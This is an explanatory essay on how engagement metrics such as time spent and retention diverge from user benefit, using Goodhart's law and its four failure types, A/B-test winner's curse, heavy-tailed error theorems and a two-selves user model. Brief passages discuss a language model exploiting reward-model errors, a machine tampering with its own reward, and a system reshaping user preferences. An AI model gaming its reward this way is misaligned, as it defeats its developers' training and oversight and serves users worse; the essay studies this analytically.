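# How engagement metrics come apart from user benefit: four kinds of Goodhart failure

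## What do engagement metrics measure, and in what ways can they fail?

Engagement metrics measure how much people use a digital product, such as how many minutes they stay, how often they come back, and whether they still use it a month later. Companies that run recommender systems (the software that picks the next post, video or song in a feed) use these metrics to guide their decisions, and chatbot makers have adopted much the same set. The metrics measure use fairly well. They also serve as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for user benefit, which is hard to measure. User benefit means how much better off people are for having used the product.

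Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that the link between a measure and what it is meant to track tends to break once someone uses the measure as a target. The law covers at least four kinds of failure, though people often quote it as if it described only one. The four have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### One user's week

Ines, an imaginary user, opens a video app for the first time on a Monday evening and watches for 12 minutes. On Tuesday morning she watches for 6 minutes, puts the phone away for 14 minutes, then watches for another 9. She skips Wednesday, watches for 20 minutes on Thursday, skips Friday, then watches for 150 minutes on Saturday night and 13 on Sunday. She does not open the app the following Monday.

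| Metric | How the count works | Result for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Sum of minutes with the app on screen | 210 minutes |
| Session length | Time spent divided by number of sessions | Mean 42 minutes, median 15 |
| Return visits | Sessions after the first one | 4 |
| Day-1 retention | Active on the day after first use? | Yes |
| Day-7 retention | Active exactly seven days after first use? | No |

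Even time spent depends on how it is measured. Google Analytics, a widely used measurement service, counts the time a web page has focus or an app is in the foreground, as Google's *[GA4] User engagement* explains. That time counts even if nobody is looking at the screen. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, capped every session at 120 minutes because people leave apps open and walk away. The same cap would cut half an hour from the time recorded for Ines's Saturday, and nobody could tell from the log alone whether she had watched or slept through that half hour.

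Session length depends on a rule for when a visit ends. The default in Google's *[GA4] Session* is 30 minutes of inactivity, so Ines's two spells on Tuesday form one session. With a 10-minute limit, the same viewing would count as six sessions with a mean of 35 minutes. Her mean also differs from her median because one long night produces most of the total. A team that looks only at the mean would picture someone who watches for 42 minutes at a sitting, which Ines never did.

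Retention measures the share of a group that returns, so each person counts only as a yes or a no. Google's *[GA4] Retention overview report* gives an example in which four people first visit on 1 October. Three return on 2 October, two on 8 October and one on 31 October, so day-1 retention is 75 percent, day-7 retention is 50 percent and day-30 retention is 25 percent. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a chatbot for questions about sports data, also counts users as retained on day 7 only if they return exactly seven days after their first active day. Under that rule, Ines counts as lost even though she used the app on five of her first seven days, while someone who opened it for ten seconds on each of two consecutive Mondays counts as retained.

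### Why companies steer by these numbers

Software automatically logs how many minutes each user spends, at almost no cost. Surveying users is slower and yields much less data. Surveys about single items reach only a small fraction of users and of the items they see, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics. Platforms therefore train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. At one platform, those predictions correlated only weakly with the real answers, typically at about 0.2.

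According to the same account, the experiments that decide whether a feature launches typically run for one or two weeks. That is long enough for minutes of use to change, but harm to users' sleep or friendships may take longer to appear. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue more generally that short-term quantities are easier to measure, so organisations that rely on metrics drift towards short-term concerns.

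The time users spend also brings in money. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said revenue was driven mainly by engaging experiences and the company's effectiveness at turning that engagement into income. Advertising supplied $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion in revenue. Li also inferred benefit from use, describing reshares and time spent as strong indicators that the system was matching content to users better. Thomas and Uminsky recount that Google made the same kind of inference in 2012, when it wrote that more watching on YouTube signalled happier viewers.

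The inference has some basis. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. The ranked feed evidently offered people something the chronological one did not, though the comparison is somewhat imprecise because the ordinary feeds' ranking also included terms for quality. The experiment doesn't show whether users benefited from the extra time they spent on the ranked feed.

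### Three accounts of user benefit

To say whether they were, one needs an account of what "good for the user" means, and there are at least three in circulation.

Momentary satisfaction is how someone feels about an item at the time. If the app had asked Ines on Saturday night, she might have given most of the videos four stars out of five. Considered preference is what someone would choose on reflection. On Sunday, tired, Ines might say she would rather have watched for half an hour and gone to bed. Measured wellbeing is the score on some instrument that need not mention the app. The Ash study, for instance, recorded life satisfaction, relationship satisfaction and sleep quality separately from its counts of sessions and messages, then tested whether the two sets of measures changed together.

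People's immediate reactions and their considered judgment can disagree in either direction. A person who follows the news of a war may dislike nearly every item and score worse on a mood scale, yet still want to keep reading after thinking it over. Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which people give in to a temptation against their considered judgment. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) credits Anwar and Hardt with a formal model of this case, in which a recommender can exploit the conflict by steering users to options that are highly engaging but not very satisfying.

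Behaviour alone is not enough to tell which case applies. What people do suggests what they want (revealed preference), but this may differ from what they say they want when asked (stated preference). *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measured how much viewing the company's recommendations generate. It says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But it makes no precise claims about welfare, because the mechanisms behind people's choices can be interpreted in different ways, and that caution seems appropriate for a study of choices.

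Surveys also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A null result on wellbeing after two weeks is therefore weak evidence that a feature is harmless. The term "user benefit" covers what users prefer on reflection and their measured wellbeing. Momentary satisfaction is evidence of benefit, and often the best available, but users can feel satisfied with a product all evening and later wish they had spent the time differently.

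### Goodhart's sentence

In the early 1970s several central banks chose monetary targets that had moved steadily with inflation. The relationships then broke down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a later account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line.

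The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, but it leaves out part of Goodhart's point. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities Goodhart described were real rather than spurious, but depended heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Similarly, minutes spent on a feed may well have tracked user benefit before its designers tried to increase them. If so, an honest analysis of data from that period would have found the link.

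### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them more formally. For a video app, for example, the goal G is user benefit, and the metric M might be minutes watched. A decision-maker who cannot observe G accepts only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold c.

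Regressional failure requires nothing beyond noise. The model is

M = G + ε,

where ε is random error. A high M usually means a high G and also a high ε, so the cases that score best on the metric are predictably less good than they look. Among ten thousand videos, the one with the longest average watch time is probably better than most. It probably also had some luck, perhaps a small audience that happened to include several people who fell asleep. How much this costs depends on how the extremes of G and of ε compare.

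In extremal failure the metric reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes. One is a change of regime:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

If y is well below x, benefit drops as soon as M passes the boundary a. A session that runs past bedtime is a likely example. In this toy model benefit starts to climb again after the drop, but in real use it may not. The failure can also happen when the assumed relationship between the metric and benefit was slightly wrong from the start. Suppose the true benefit of a session of t minutes is t − t²/200, in arbitrary units. Benefit is 9.5 at 10 minutes and 18 at 20 minutes, so a team whose users rarely stay longer will see something very close to a straight line. But benefit peaks at 100 minutes and is back to zero at 200.

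Garrabrant's post adds a geometric example, in which points are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that is cut off at a circular boundary. Proxy and goal are correlated in this distribution. With few draws, the point with the highest proxy value tends to be good on the goal too, but with enough draws, that point lies where the boundary reaches furthest in the proxy's direction, and the goal is only average there because the boundary, rather than the correlation, now determines the result.

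Causal failure arises when someone raises the metric by a route that does not pass through the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three structures, and each has a counterpart in product design:

- *Shared cause.* Interest in a subject makes people both watch longer and gain more. A team that raises everyone's interest to the maximum, say by showing only favourite topics, may raise minutes and benefit together, but whatever relation remains between the two now comes from the leftover errors, so minutes are a poor guide to further changes.
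- *Intermediary.* Benefit makes people think of the app, and thinking of the app makes them open it. A notification supplies the thought directly, and visits rise whether or not the last one was any use.
- *Manipulation of the metric.* The next video starts by itself and the clock runs on.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, compared sessions above and below nine thresholds, from 2 to 38 minutes. At every threshold, users returned sooner after the longer sessions. The paper states that this result is observational, but it also presents its findings as a chain of arrows from deeper actions to longer sessions to faster revisits to retention. A hurried team could easily read the arrows as causal and try to lengthen sessions. People who like an app may simply stay longer and come back sooner, in which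 case lengthening their sessions would not make them return any faster.

Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the platform's metric is M = G + X, where X is a part of the score unrelated to the platform's goal. An agent who knows this formula chooses by its own metric, the product of X and its private goal, so that its goal is well served wherever X is high. When the platform selects for high M, it also selects for high X, and so unintentionally promotes the agent's goal. For example, a maker of cooking videos who learns that the feed rewards minutes might stretch a two-minute recipe to ten. If the platform also pays by the minute, it has changed what the maker wants, and the case becomes a cobra effect, named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

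### Choosing among things and changing them

Garrabrant's test for distinguishing causal failure from the other kinds is whether it disappears when one samples a case where the proxy is already high, instead of acting to raise it. If session length and benefit are correlated, sessions that ran long without intervention will have been better on average. But if a platform makes other sessions longer by removing stopping points, the correlation does not guarantee that users benefit more. Noise in the metric and the danger of extreme values affect both procedures.

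Manheim and Garrabrant add that getting the causal structure wrong still does harm when someone is only selecting, because it makes regressional or extremal failure worse. So although the test identifies a mechanism, it doesn't show that selection is safe.

Selection is also harder to separate from intervention in engagement products than in the textbook case. Garrabrant's example of pure selection is choosing among algorithms by their performance on test inputs, where the choice doesn't affect the performance. A feed that puts a video at the top selects from a catalogue without changing it, but the choice affects what Ines does, since she now watches that video instead of another or instead of stopping. In the 2017 post, Garrabrant admits to having no good AI example of causal failure and suggests that AI systems can easily avoid it. Recommenders and chatbots seem to be such an example,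 because they constantly influence people's behaviour.

### Items, versions and users

"The platform maximizes engagement" is ambiguous because platforms use engagement metrics in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between metrics used inside a ranking function, metrics used to decide whether to launch a product change, metrics that serve as team goals over six to twelve months, and metrics that the whole company reports. To study failures, it helps to group these uses by what the metric is used to choose, which is mainly items to show, versions of the product to ship, or users to cater to. Time spent can fail as a metric for each of these choices, for a different reason in each case.

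The system usually scores each item with a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance of a click and the expected watch time, and shows the items with the highest scores. Because it chooses from a vast number of candidates and every prediction contains error, regressional failure is always present. The people who make the items can also study which items get shown, which makes adversarial failure possible.

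Companies compare versions of a product with A/B tests, which assign users at random to one version or another. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an A/B test at Pinterest of a model designed to bring people back to things they had saved. Sessions longer than five minutes rose by 0.41 percent, time in the app by 0.39 percent and the number of active users by 0.1 percent. Random assignment supports the claim that the new version caused the extra minutes. It cannot show that the extra minutes benefited users, because the minutes themselves were not randomized, and a version can add minutes either by helping people find things or by making things slower to find. Without random assignment, even the claim that the new version caused the change is doubtful. *Sports Agent* compares an old system in July 2026 with a new one in October and finds day-7 retention 2.39 times as high, but the sports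 calendar might account for part of the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, so a product that maximizes total minutes will be designed mainly for them, even if nobody intends this. Averages can also mislead. Suppose four people spend 5, 10, 15 and 90 minutes a day on a product, for a mean of 30. If the two lightest users leave, the mean rises to 52.5, although nobody spends more time on the product. Some standard reports calculate averages this way. For example, the engagement graph in Google's retention report includes only users who return.

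Selection among users also draws a product towards its heaviest users, for whom the usual relation between minutes and benefit may fail. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for checking fast metrics against slow outcomes in experiments, builds on this possibility. A proxy can agree well with the outcome overall but mislead in some segments of users, and the paper proposes treating this as an early warning of Goodhart-style problems.

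### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional failure hardly belongs under Goodhart's name. If height predicts basketball skill imperfectly, the tallest player will often not be the best, but seven-footers are still better on average than shorter men, and the relationship between height and skill has not collapsed. The objection seems historically correct, and Garrabrant partly concedes the point by calling this type by far the most benign and advising people to choose the highest scorer anyway. The category is still useful in practice, because a team whose top-scoring videos disappoint needs to know how much disappointment noise alone would produce before it looks for a more serious cause.

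The same reply calls "adversarial" too broad and a different sort of category, because it refers to agents while the others refer to statistics. The label covers a creator who pads videos, an executive who inflates reported earnings for a bonus, and a machine that tampers with its own reward. David Manheim, answering below the post, agreed that this part of the scheme was the least clear. He added that every failure involving several agents is at bottom one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who causes it, but we still have to determine whether it happens through noise, extreme values or a broken causal path.

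Real cases will therefore mix types, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. Autoplay raises minutes by a route that bypasses benefit, extends some sessions into hours that the old data don't cover, and rewards creators who make videos that nobody bothers to switch off. Other cases don't clearly fit any one type. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider a system that learns to satisfy people's preferences and finds it easier to change those preferences. They leave open whether this is extremal failure, causal failure or a fifth kind. A feed that slowly changes what its users like would raise the same difficulty.

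The boundaries between the four kinds of failure are unclear, but the classification is still useful because each kind calls for a different response. A more accurate measure helps when the problem is noise. More accurate timing doesn't help with autoplay, because the minutes are real and the problem is how the product obtained them. A team has to test whether autoplay itself increases user benefit. A test on twenty-minute sessions is weak evidence about three-hour sessions, so teams need to limit how far they push the metric. If creators are gaming the metric, they will adapt to an improved version too.

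## How much is lost when products pick whatever scores highest?

A feed that ranks thousands of videos by predicted watch time will put some of them at the top partly because of errors in their scores. How much users lose depends on how large the errors are compared with real differences in benefit, how often extreme errors occur, and whether they fall mostly on the better or the worse videos. In the simplest case, the loss is moderate and easy to calculate.

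### Expected benefit at a given score

Take the noise model again, with an item's score M = G + ε. Benefit G has mean μ and variance σ_G², and the error ε has mean zero and variance σ_ε² and is independent of G. If G and ε both follow bell curves, the expected benefit of an item rises in a straight line with its score. The slope of that line is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because ε is independent of G, the covariance is simply σ_G², so

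E[G | M = m] = μ + [σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²)] × (m − μ).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from benefit. Because this share is always below 1, a high scorer's expected benefit is closer to the average than its score is. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is why the failure is called "regressional".

Suppose both variances equal 1 and the mean is zero. The correlation between score and benefit is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and an item's expected benefit is half its score. The table shows what happens when a product picks the top scorer from larger and larger pools.

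| Items to choose from | Score of the top scorer | Its expected benefit | Benefit of the best item | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Both the shortfall and the benefit grow with the pool. An item picked at random would have an expected benefit of zero, so picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 items helps the user considerably, even though they get only half the benefit the score predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant call the shortfall unavoidable for any inexact metric. A team can still allow for it by multiplying each score's distance from the mean by the fraction in the formula.

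The correction leaves the ranking unchanged if every score is equally noisy, but it can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a video with a small audience scores 3 with an error variance of 3, while a widely watched one scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected benefits are 0.75 and 1.2, so the widely watched video is the better pick despite its lower score.

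### Errors in real engagement data

Some of the error comes from time when nobody is there, as when people leave a tab open or switch off the television while a streaming device keeps playing. The trade publication VideoWeek reported an analysis by the advertising firm GroupM and the measurement company iSpot of hundreds of millions of streamed advertisements from the first half of 2021. On average, 8 to 10 percent played with the television off. For dongles, sticks and game consoles the figure was 17 percent, because the attached device often gets no signal that the television is off. Apps built into the television mostly avoided the problem. The analysis counted advertisements, but the programmes around them presumably kept playing too.

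Some clicks are also accidental. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, studied how long Yahoo users stayed on advertisers' pages. The times for a typical advertisement fell into up to three clusters, and the shortest, at around 1.8 seconds in their example, appeared to come from people who had tapped by accident and gone straight back. When the researchers removed such clicks from the training data of Yahoo's click-prediction model, click-through itself rose by 3.9 percent and revenue by 0.2 percent.

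Other errors come from people who are paying attention. According to *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023), viewers need time to decide whether they like a video, so they spend time on videos they don't end up liking. Watch time also depends on the video's length. A reader may spend longer on a badly written page because it is harder to follow.

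Collecting more data helps with only some of these errors. One sleeping viewer has a negligible effect on an average over a million viewers, but a confusing page slows everyone down, so its average reading time stays too high no matter how many people read it. The confusing page also violates the assumption that error is independent of benefit, because its bad writing both adds minutes and makes the page less useful.

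### Versions that win A/B tests

Product teams face the same problem when they launch a version because its estimated effect on engagement in an A/B test is high enough. Chance pushes some estimates up and others down, and versions whose estimates it pushed up are more likely to be launched. The estimates for launched versions are therefore too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse, even though each test on its own was unbiased.

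Suppose a new version raises time spent by 0.1 percent, the standard error of the test is 0.1 percentage points, and the company requires a statistically significant gain, which by the usual standard means an estimate above 0.196 percent. About one such test in six will pass, and those that pass will show an average gain of about 0.25 percent, two and a half times the true effect. If the true effect were 0.4 percent, nearly every test would pass and the exaggeration would almost disappear. The exaggeration is worst for small improvements, which are most of what remains to be found in a mature product.

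Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* corrects the results of Amazon's A/B tests from 2023. It treats the tests as if they had all followed one launch rule based on an engagement metric, and shrinks each estimate by the same kind of fraction as in the formula above. The corrected total effect of the launched features was 41 percent of the uncorrected total. The correction also changed which teams seemed to have contributed most. One product group's share of the total fell by about half, while another's rose by around 40 percent. A company that allocates budgets by uncorrected results would have rewarded some groups for luck.

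Kessler's figure depends on a model in which true effects follow a bell curve and features don't interact. Repeating the tests gives more direct evidence. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests, with a median of 2.4 million users, of website changes, such as rounded buttons, that others had claimed produced large gains. All eight effects were substantially smaller than the earlier claims. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

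Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats. Shrinking every estimate by a common rule brought the original estimates about 12 percent closer to the repeats. A method that shrank large estimates less brought them 21 percent closer, because a few changes really had unusually large effects and the common rule had shrunk their estimates too much.

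Noise can also mislead a company about which metric to trust. People who watch a lot tend to keep their subscriptions. If chance puts a few more of them in one arm of a test, that arm will show both higher engagement and higher retention, even if the new version does nothing. Over many tests, gains in engagement will then seem to predict gains in retention. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives clickbait as an example of something that could raise engagement without the expected effect on retention.

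Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove this bias, though putting more users in each test reduces it. Chou and colleagues split the users in each test, then used one part of the data to choose the winner and the rest to measure its effect. In 123 tests at Netflix, the uncorrected totals were consistently too high. One launch rule had looked far better than another but turned out to be about equal to it.

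### When extreme errors are common

The table above assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one item in a thousand has a logging fault that adds an enormous, varying amount to its score, and that these faults are unrelated to the items' benefit. Whenever the pool contains a faulty item, the one with the largest fault scores highest, and its expected benefit is only average. The top scorer's expected benefit now rises from about 1.08 with 10 items to 1.60 with 100, then falls to 0.84 with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

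This is a crude version of what happens when error is heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: a variable X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. A bell curve's tail shrinks much faster. In the example with two bell curves, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a benefit of 3 and an error of 3 as from no benefit and an error of 6. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a high score is more likely to come from one huge error.

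Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. Both theorems assume that error is independent of benefit and that a decision-maker accepts everything that scores above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the error's tail shrinks fast enough, as a bell curve's does, and benefit has no upper limit, the expected benefit of what passes grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and benefit has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected benefit of what passes returns to the average for all items, even though the scores keep rising.

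Their main concern is training language models against a reward model. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If those errors are heavy-tailed, a model could occasionally produce an output with an extremely high reward and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty and no gain in real usefulness. The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them, and the authors think other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary penalty.

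In one model from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error in the score follows a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, expected benefit rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average across all items. During the drop, score and benefit are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

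This happens because power-law errors that pass a large minimum exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to that minimum. Suppose errors follow a power law with exponent 3.5 and an item needs a score of at least 10 to pass. An item with a benefit of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large average 15, for a total score of 16. An item with no benefit needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average about 16.7, so the useless item has the higher expected score among items that pass.

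A high overall correlation between score and benefit gives little protection when the error follows a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, with a correlation of 0.99, selecting a smaller share than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. If the error is bell-shaped instead, their rough formula suggests that a correlation of 0.99 would allow selection down to about one item in 50 billion.

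The loss depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with that of benefit. If benefit has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score becomes an excellent guide to benefit at the top. Large A/B tests may be close to this favourable case when the aim is to increase engagement itself. Averaging over many users makes the error in each estimate roughly bell-shaped, while true effects appear heavy-tailed in the Meta data. If so, the very largest measured gains are mostly real gains in engagement, and the winner's curse mainly affects the modest ones.

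### When errors fall on the worst items

Accepting everything above a threshold can't do worse on average than choosing at random, as long as error is independent of benefit. An item with more benefit needs less luck to pass, so it is always at least as likely to pass as an item with less. Heavy-tailed error can wipe out this advantage, but selection does worse than chance only if errors favour the worse items.

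In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the metric's error averages zero at every level of benefit and always has the same variance, so the metric would look fair in any ordinary check. But extreme errors are somewhat more common among the worst items. As the score needed for selection rises, the expected benefit of the selected items falls without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts the possible results of increasingly strict selection into four classes.

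| Class | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and benefit approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed benefit, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The score tells less and less about differences among the top scorers, but benefit still approaches its maximum | Two bell curves |
| Weak | Expected benefit stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed benefit, independent heavy-tailed error |
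| Strong | Expected benefit falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where benefit is lowest |

The 2024 paper used "strong" more loosely, for any case where stricter selection reduces benefit. Its power-law example, in which benefit falls back to the average, counts as weak under the newer definitions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when benefit and error both follow bell curves, dependence between them does little harm as long as benefit varies more than error. Even when it doesn't, stricter selection lowers benefit in that model only if score and benefit were already negatively correlated, which a team could discover by checking a sample of ordinary items.

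That reassurance doesn't hold when errors are heavy-tailed. In the paper's example of the strong class, the largest errors go to the items with the least benefit, and expected benefit falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling a high threshold cuts expected benefit to about a quarter when the tail parameter is 3, and to about a sixteenth when it is 5, even though 5 means fewer extreme errors. A team therefore has to know which items the extreme errors fall on, as well as how heavy the tail is.

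El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose user comes to want whatever they have been shown. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimated this effect. Measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while another scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this toy model isn't compelling evidence about real products. The measure's error also comes from a wrong assumption about the user, so this is partly an example of extremal failure. It does show that the option with the highest measured score can be a very poor choice even when measure and goal are well correlated across all the options.

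### The tails of watch time and conversation length

Time spent on web pages seems to be heavy-tailed. In *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, Liu, White and Dumais (2010) analysed 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 visits each and fitted a Weibull distribution to each page. In this distribution, the chance that a visit lasts longer than t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The distribution is heavy-tailed by the definition above when k is below 1, as it was for 98.5 percent of the pages. On those pages, the longer people have stayed, the less likely they are to leave in the next moment.

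The difference can be large. If the time scale is one minute and the curve is exponential (k = 1), about one visit in 22,000 lasts longer than ten minutes. With k = 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, about one in 150 does.

But the theorems depend on the tail of the error, and these are the tails of the metric. A very long visit may come from an abandoned tab or from someone absorbed in a long article, and the two look the same in the log. Selection works well if most long visits are absorbed reading, because the heavy tail then comes largely from benefit, but the gain from selection could vanish if most are abandoned tabs. Liu and colleagues also left out the last page of every session, because they couldn't tell when the visit to it ended, so they probably missed many abandoned tabs. Their test of fit covered the whole distribution, so it is weak evidence about the rarest and longest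 visits.

There is even less evidence about chatbots. There seems to be no comparable published analysis of how long conversations last, let alone of how accurately their length measures benefit. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to text. Scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly bell-shaped, which suggests light-tailed error, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Those models predicted human approval of single responses, so the result is weak evidence about a system that rewards long conversations. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring tails in real applications as future work.

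A team can limit the danger without waiting for that work by capping the minutes that count from any one visit, as the Ash study did at 120. An error with a fixed upper limit can't be heavy-tailed, and the cap keeps a single abandoned session from deciding a ranking. But the cap also discards any real benefit beyond it, and it doesn't correct smaller errors that consistently favour worse items, such as the extra minutes people spend on a confusing page.

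## What happens when session length is pushed past its usual range?

Once sessions get long enough, time spent can stop tracking user benefit, even if it is measured perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even on a platform that wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

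### A user with two selves

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. A forward-looking self decides whether to open the app and, when it gets the chance, whether to leave. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one before the forward-looking self gets a say. Four quantities describe the content and the user's alternatives:

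- *Value, v:* what an average item is worth to the forward-looking self while it is still interested.
- *Span, q:* the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *Moreishness, p:* the chance that an item pulls the user on to the next one whether or not they want to continue.
- *Outside option, W:* what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes.

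Suppose Ines opens the video app. At first she wants to be there. After each item there is a chance of 1 − q that she has had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item gives her a net gain of v − W. Then comes a phase in which she has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to hold her. It may contain no items at all, if the last one she wanted doesn't pull her on. On average it contains p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and cost her W each. Adding the two phases gives

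expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Utility here means user benefit as Ines's forward-looking self judges it. That self knows how sessions tend to go, so Ines never opens the app if its expected utility is negative.

When p is zero, the last term of each formula disappears. People who stay longer because their interest lasts longer then also gain more, so a platform is right to treat their session length as a sign of benefit.

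### Two ways to lengthen a session

Let W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 2. With no moreishness, Ines watches five items on average and gains 5 units of utility. Now suppose the platform either raises moreishness alone, perhaps by shortening the countdown before the next video starts, or picks funnier videos, which are harder to leave but also more worthwhile, so that v = 2 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness p | Items per session, if she visits | Utility when only p rises | Utility when value rises too |
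|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 13.6 | She stays away | 0 |

With the shorter countdown, sessions double in length while utility falls from 5 to 0. If p rises above 5/6, Ines quits, and her sessions drop from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". A platform that tracked only session length would see steady progress and then a sudden, puzzling loss.

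With the funnier videos, utility rises to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5 and sessions last six items. Utility then falls while sessions keep getting longer, until it reaches zero at about 13.6 items. This is extremal failure, because utility rises with session length over the usual range but falls beyond it. Between five and six items, each extra item comes with an extra unit of utility, so a team that extrapolated from that range would expect a session of 13.6 items to provide 13.6 units of utility.

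The shorter countdown is closer to causal failure. It adds items without adding value, so even the smallest push does harm. Longer sessions would still be associated with more benefit in the data. When p is 0.5 and v is 2, ten-item sessions give Ines about 6.9 units on average and one-item sessions give her 1, because sessions mostly run long when her interest lasts. But raising p from 0 to 0.5 cut her overall average from 5 to 4.

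Sessions can also get longer while the user benefits less, even without moreishness. Suppose p stays at zero, but the platform favours recipes that makers have split into many short parts. Span rises to 0.9 and value falls to 1.3. Sessions again double to ten items, and utility drops to 3, even though Ines wants to see every part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best content for the user, it has either more moreishness, or more span and less value.

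They also prove that users lose little when a platform maximizes session length, provided that no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is between 1.9 and 2.1, and the best content holds people for five items, the loss is at most about 1.2 units.

### Why the logs look the same

In both versions of the example, sessions last six items when p is 0.5. They also last six items if the platform raises q to 5/6 and leaves p at zero and v at 2, which gives a utility of 6. An A/B test would show the same 20 percent gain in length for all three changes, although two raise utility by 20 percent and the other lowers it by 20 percent.

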